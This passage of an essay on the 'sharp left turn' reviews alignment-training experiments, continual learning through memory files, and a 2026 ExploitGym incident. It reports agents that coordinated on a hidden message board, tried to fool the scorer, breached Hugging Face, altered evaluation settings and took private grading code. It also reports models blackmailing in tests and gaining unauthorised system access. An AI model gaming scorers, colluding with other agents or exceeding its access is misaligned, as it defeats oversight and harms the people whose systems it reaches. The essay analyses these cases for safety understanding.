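| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Every example in the second and third rows shows a model refusing to do the wrong thing, so a process that scored only outcomes would have treated them alike. The rows differ in how fully the model explains itself, and the examples with better explanations cut the bad choices from 15% to about 3%. This is direct evidence that feedback on content can improve behavior in ways that feedback on results can't. However, the explanations were in the responses users see, because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning.

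The last row matters most for the sharp left turn because its training data least resembles the tests. In that data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated audit, whereas training on test-like dilemmas improved behavior little outside the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on test-like dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

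In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further runs, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but this training also rewarded harmless behaviour.

### When the effect fades

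OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested a similar idea on a model similar in size to o4-mini, with a less encouraging result. Midtraining is a stage between the original training on text and the later training on tasks. In this stage, one copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs chose the right action. A second copy trained on the same number of documents in which AIs chose the wrong action, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning by reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

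On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. The differences mostly disappeared in conversations, where both midtrained models did as well as the third or better. On one benchmark, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the one that had read about good ones. On agentic tasks, the models' average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning had more effect than the documents.

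OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment, good or bad, may make the subject more salient to a model. The amount of text can't explain why Anthropic did better, since some of its successful experiments used less than a tenth as much as OpenAI's. Two other differences look more important. Anthropic's documents described the character of the model itself and gave reasons, while OpenAI's mostly described other AIs making choices. Anthropic also followed the documents with training that rewarded harmlessness, which OpenAI deliberately left out. Nobody has yet tested these differences separately in both set-ups.

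*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) concludes that whether safety training helps or hurts depends on how the training environment is designed. In December 2026, seven months after Lindsey's company published the best results available, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

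Prediction (c) is that intended goals do not generalise to new domains along with abilities. In these experiments they sometimes do, and the content of the training makes a large difference. These results are better than Yudkowsky's argument implies, but they fall well short of Millidge's claim that alignment generalises further than capabilities.

### Dog breeders and parents

Some critics of the evolution argument think training is more like selective breeding. Breeders choose their animals' surroundings and which traits to reward, much as developers choose the text, tasks and scores used in training. Dogs are an encouraging example. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of a stress hormone, and respond strongly to human faces. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked.

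Developers can also shape a model more precisely than breeders can shape an animal. Gradient descent adjusts every weight after each batch, while a breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear. A language model learns the concept of human welfare from its training text, whereas no breeder can put that concept into a dog's genome.

The comparison with dog breeding corrects one fault in the evolution argument, which judges people by a goal that nobody chose. But people who choose a reward may not know everything it rewards. Anthropic's researchers chose the programming tasks in the 2025 study, and the tasks rewarded cheating. A company that rewards answers users like may get flattery. Dogs have also never become more capable than their breeders, so dog breeding provides no evidence about goals that have to survive such a change. A superintelligent dog might still love people but prefer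 to replace them with ideal owners.

Pope prefers to compare AI training with learning over a human lifetime. Brains and language models both learn from prediction errors and rewards, and both take in a great deal of language. The relevant question is then how a person's rewards shape their values, and inclusive fitness hardly matters. Pope claims only that comparing training with a lifetime is more informative than comparing it with evolution, which he considers a very low bar.

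The comparison between AI training and raising a child has an obvious gap, because parents can't redesign a child's reward system. People often enjoy humiliating a rival or getting away with a lie, whatever their parents would like. Developers can change a model's reward, so breeding is the better comparison in that respect. Nobody would have expected from either comparison that a few faulty programming tasks could turn a model toward sabotage. Recent rewards don't usually change people's characters that much.

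### From small models to stronger ones

Experiments on AI are better evidence about AI than any of these comparisons, but the sharp left turn is a claim about systems more capable than those tested. Mowshowitz objects that expecting today's results to carry over to them assumes the point in dispute.

Pope proposed a partial test in 2023. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and suggested picking one of each at random to see whether the advance makes the technique less effective. He expected some interference, which ordinary engineering could fix. The blackmail problem fits that forecast fairly well. Safety training based on conversations was good enough for chatbots, but not once models began to use tools. Kutasov and colleagues then found training that worked better, but they had time to find it because the models were too weak for the failure to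 be catastrophic.

Researchers can test whether a remedy for misbehaviour also works on somewhat larger models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents developing training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Size and computing power are different measures, but forecasts of ability have been tested over a much wider range than remedies for misbehaviour.

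Tests can also miss rare failures. A model that behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. The tests offer only a few ways to misbehave, and a more capable system may find others the testers never thought of. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

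In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to poor operational security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often released models would do the same.

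A capable model may also recognise when it is being tested. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used models whose original training came before the blackmail scenario was published, so it could not have included the scenario. OpenAI warns that training on documents about alignment might make a model better at noticing evaluations without making it better behaved. Its test scores would then improve with no change in its behaviour elsewhere.

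## AI systems in use

A model's weights normally stay fixed after its release, so the system has to store anything it learns during use outside them. In 2026, systems usually stored it in a file.

### One note, two copies

Suppose a business gives an AI agent a program whose tests keep failing. The agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. On the ninth attempt it finds that all the tests pass if the database starts before the web server, and it writes this in a notes file. The next morning a second copy of the agent, with the same weights, gets a related task, reads the note and begins where the first copy stopped.

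The first copy learned a fact about one company's software that no training text could have contained. The error messages and its own reasoning about what they could mean corrected its mistakes. One sentence remained when the session ended, but the eight failed attempts were lost. The developers' training had given the copy general habits, such as testing code and writing things down, but this episode was not part of that training, and no score from it changed the weights.

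A business wants a working program, and the tests are only a proxy for one. If a coding agent found that every test passes once it deletes the failing one, it could save that finding to a file. A second copy of the agent would then learn to cheat from a file that perhaps no person reads, although anyone who opened it would understand it at once.

The Asterisk magazine article *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the Village, where an agent decides after every 40 actions what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent condenses it, and the next session starts from the condensed version. If each summary kept 95% of the useful details, only 36% of the original ones would be left after 20 summaries. In practice the agent chooses what to keep, so a detail it uses often is more likely to survive than one it rarely needs.

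### Three places to keep what a system learns

| Where the learning sits | How long it lasts | Can people read it? | Use in products in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current input (in-context learning) | Until the session ends | Yes | Universal among leading models |
| Stored notes and summaries | Until someone deletes them | Usually | Standard in ChatGPT, Claude and coding agents |
| Weights changed after release | Until later training overwrites it | Hardly | No known leading model |

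Language models can learn in context from long inputs. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (Samuel Knoche, 2026) compares an input of 128,000 tokens to a 300-page book, and some models now accept more than a million tokens. But the input does not change the model's weights. Knoche likens the models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who can follow a conversation but form no new lasting memories, and who manage with diaries and whiteboards.

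AI systems store memories as text, much like a diary. ChatGPT and Claude summarise past conversations into a profile and insert it at the start of the next conversation. Coding agents load a file of instructions at the start of each session, and when an agent fills its context window, software compresses hours of its work into a few thousand tokens.

Keeping more information can greatly improve performance even when the learner stays the same. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports an example from ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. The official set-up discarded a model's private reasoning after each action and eventually dropped its older actions too. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and had older material summarised instead of dropped. The model's score on the public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a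 sixth as much. The comparison isolates the effect of retention well, but only within a single task, so it doesn't show whether the gains would continue over a thousand tasks.

Learning by changing the weights is at an earlier stage. Knoche describes two designs from Google researchers, Titans and Hope, in which part of the network keeps changing during use. In one experiment, a model had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few written sources. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost much of the first language after learning the second. A version with three sets of weights that changed at different speeds kept nearly all of it. The largest model in these experiments had about 8 billion weights. Cost is another obstacle, because companies save money by serving many customers from one set of weights, and this kind of learning would give each customer a different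 set.

When Knoche wrote, no leading model learned by changing its weights after release. Consistent with this, the detailed reports on that summer's security incidents describe agents learning from files and messages. A company could have introduced weight-based learning by November without announcing it, but stored text was clearly the main way that systems in use accumulated knowledge.

### A message board nobody planned

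In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a secret code as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI reading the records.

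The board remained after the agent that started it finished its run. That agent left a dossier of its work to a newcomer with the same task and, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, but it also found crashes and quarrels and could not say how much the coordination helped overall.

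OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces agents' habit of sharing notes to their training. On 12 May an agent left a note asking whether others had found a missing file. Such notes usually began as one agent's memory aid, and other agents that found them realised they could collaborate in the same place. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of other training in which agents were meant to work together, and its severe forms became more common during a training run.

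This differs from the worked case, where nothing was visible to the training process. Here the outer loop helped produce agents that pool what they know, which then pooled things their developers did not want. Human history has a rough parallel, since natural selection presumably favoured the ability to learn from others long before anyone used it to learn about contraception.

Agents also rebuilt the board after an earlier version was lost. By 4 July, traffic had knocked out the internal service that carried it. Security staff erased the messages when they rebuilt the service, without understanding what they were. Agents in a new round of tests had a board running again by 8 July. The Polar Inuit went without kayaks for about 40 years after the people who could build them died. The agents recovered in days because the ability and tendency to build a board were in their weights.

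According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), on 19 July five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

The board preserved a mistake as well as it preserved the agents' discoveries, much as Byrnes would expect of a community that shares ideas without weeding out the bad ones. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret code for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scorer would also check *how* they had obtained the code. OpenAI's version made no such check, but the agents spent days trying to fool one, and their scores did not improve. An agent's run ended once it submitted an answer, so none could report that the cheat had worked.

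### What a proof checker adds

Mathematicians can get a reliable check on their work, which those agents lacked. Lean, a computer language for writing proofs, has a checker that accepts a step only if it follows from the steps before it. Developers can have an AI search for plausible proofs and use Lean to check them, so that the AI gradually gets better at proving things. Byrnes names AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover as early systems of this kind.

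A proof checker's feedback is far more specific than a count of descendants. If one step fails, the checker identifies it, and the prover can repair that step and keep the rest. The checker's result also doesn't depend on whether the training data contained a similar proof.

But the checker doesn't indicate which steps to try. If a proof took 100 steps and each step offered ten plausible moves, there would be 10^100 routes to search, so a prover needs some way to judge which are promising. The checker also doesn't reward short proofs over long, roundabout ones, since both pass.

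In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that, as far as he knew, no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture on its own. He expected proof checkers to take AI a long way in mathematics. His main point was that people had built the whole subject without them, relying on a sense of what is plausible that also works in law, macroeconomics, military strategy and moral philosophy, where no program can certify an answer.

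He also thought that the AI models of the time could not make their corrections last. A mistake corrected in one conversation would still be there at the start of the next. This has partly changed. An agent can now delete a bad note, and later copies will read the corrected file. But the mistake is still in the weights and may return whenever the corrected file is missing from the input.

AI systems have improved less clearly at making judgements when no checker can test them. MINT describes work by Kirgis and colleagues on AI agents doing open-ended research. The agents misjudged what was good enough to publish, were poor at backing out of dead ends, and responded unimaginatively when a study's design turned out to be flawed. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a strong model in the summer of 2026, repeated nearly all these failures.

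The lack of a checker can't be the whole explanation, because agents also struggle in some fields that have one. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, by OpenAI's own figures, its agents succeed at 79% of the checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. Programmers can test such code automatically, but tests are less reliable than Lean because they cover only some cases and an agent may find a way to pass them without doing the job. With Lean, the main risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means, which they have to check themselves.

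Lean, a proof checker, corrects an AI's beliefs about mathematics but not its aims, because it accepts a valid proof whatever the AI's reasons for writing it.

### How fast AI research is moving

In 2023, Pope acknowledged two ways AI progress could still become very fast. AI systems might contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or an AI might gather its own data, for example by running and analysing biology experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expected either to be milder than the jump in human capability, because neither would suddenly introduce a learner thousands of times faster than anything before it.

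Byrnes objects to measuring the second route by the amount of data. In his own field, neuroscience, he often needs no new measurements because the data are already in a badly analysed paper. An AI with good judgement could therefore learn a great deal from existing data before it did anything noticeable, such as ordering laboratory equipment.

The first route is already in use. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, although the company says people are still central to the work. Anthropic goes further in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, warning that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #193*). Companies use such filings to list anything that might alarm investors, so the wording may partly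 reflect legal caution.

Mowshowitz wrote on 19 November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but might not. Ege Erdil, one of the three critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, expects them to take longer.

Much depends on experiments, which AI may not speed up as much as it speeds up thinking. Suppose AI makes the thinking and programming in a research project ten times faster, while the experiments take as long as before. If experiments used to fill half the time, the project speeds up by

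1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8 times.

If they filled only a tenth of the time, it speeds up by about 5.3 times. Two people could therefore agree on how good the AI is and still differ by a factor of three on the pace.

Both numbers are far smaller than Pope's 100,000. Byrnes's story of the absent demigod, however, depends on how much people learned between her visits, and the events of July 2026 provide a measurement of that. By Greenblatt's account, the agents had their general-purpose cheat within four hours. They were inside Hugging Face's systems in under three days. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July, nearly 11 days after the first message on the rebuilt board. One internal team had noticed an agent using an earlier board in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know what it meant.

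OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags trouble, but it wasn't using it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, so the delay had little to do with how fast people think.

### What the agents were after

Agents broke into a site full of datasets, and METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than looking for the answers. Many had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

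In training, a passing score normally goes with a task done properly, as sex once went with births. In ExploitGym, the two no longer went together. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board during the attack were among those 198. An agent that cared about doing the task as intended would have reported that it was stuck, but these agents kept looking for a way to pass.

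This case only partly fits the proxy version. Sex was a good proxy until circumstances changed, but OpenAI found that this reward was already faulty during training. One agent that had to recreate a software package found a way to copy the original and earned a high reward. Training also reinforced attempts to probe hidden files and settings, which grew more common over the run. So at least some of the problem came from rewarding the wrong thing, as in the 2025 cheating study.

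Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would inform the rest, so a wish for high scores doesn't explain all of their behavior either. METR noticed a general inclination to help "peers". Agents also adopted one another's goals. One stopped after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but carried on after another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused outright, and a few took destructive steps to block the transfer of private data.

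All this rests largely on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced them. There were also more than a thousand very long transcripts, so METR had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that it says are often unreliable.

Aims can also interfere with beliefs, which complicates Yudkowsky's claim that the world corrects beliefs but not aims. Anthropic named motivated reasoning as one cause of its own models' break-ins that summer. For example, a model in a security test might believe that its surroundings are simulated and then find evidence that they are real. If it is set on finishing its task, it may discount the evidence and keep the false belief.

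Behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure in ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and tooling of the public ChatGPT. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's users but less so about the model's aims, because good behaviour that depends on particular instructions may not survive a change of setting.

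### When goals change after the tests

So far, companies have tested models after most of their learning was over. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) argues that this will no longer be the case as systems learn more while in use, and suggests three ways their goals could change.

One way AI systems in use could learn bad behaviour is through their work. Developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but they don't choose what a customer's business rewards. People paid by the hour can become less honest about their hours, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. An agent that keeps notes on what closes a sale might also get better at manipulation.

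The second way is through reflection. An agent that has to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where the two conflict, and may settle them by ranking one above the other. Until recently, that ranking was lost when the conversation ended. An agent with a memory can save the ranking as a rule, which later copies of the agent may treat as settled.

The third is through spread between copies. If many copies share a memory, a goal that one of them writes down can reach the rest. Alex Mallen, whose argument the post summarises, points out that goals to influence future copies have an advantage, because they give an agent a reason to write them down. Goals would then spread among AI systems like an epidemic, as Kulveit describes ideas spreading. The go-ahead on the message board is a small example, although it happened inside a test and nobody knows whether it would have lasted.

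Testing gets harder in all three cases. Before release, a developer can put one model through thousands of invented situations, but can't easily invent the months of connected experience that an agent will later have in its memory. Testing the agents during use is possible but expensive. A thousand test situations for each of 10,000 customers' agents makes ten million tests, and the results would be out of date a few months later.

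Tests already miss failures even without any such learning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. In limited internal use, the model failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring that follows a whole task before restoring limited access. The company published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

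Developers can intervene in AI systems in ways that natural selection could not intervene in humans. Natural selection provided no way to read people's notes, recall a whole generation, or change every living brain at once. After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. For the most serious alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New training rewards agents for reporting a broken task instead of forcing a result.

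This power matters a lot while learning stays in text, because a person can search a memory file for a bad rule and delete it. The continual-learning post expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will be good enough for systems whose memories are readable and can change behaviour only to a limited extent. It also expresses hope that companies will not give the public agents whose weights can drift without limit, since nobody could read those changes directly or easily remove them.

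Even with text, the developer has to notice the problem and correct it in both the weights and the notes. Erasing the board in early July did not change the weights, and the agents built another. Retraining the weights leaves existing notes in place. Many of those notes are in customers' files, which the developer may have no right to open, and the retrained model will read them at the start of its next session.
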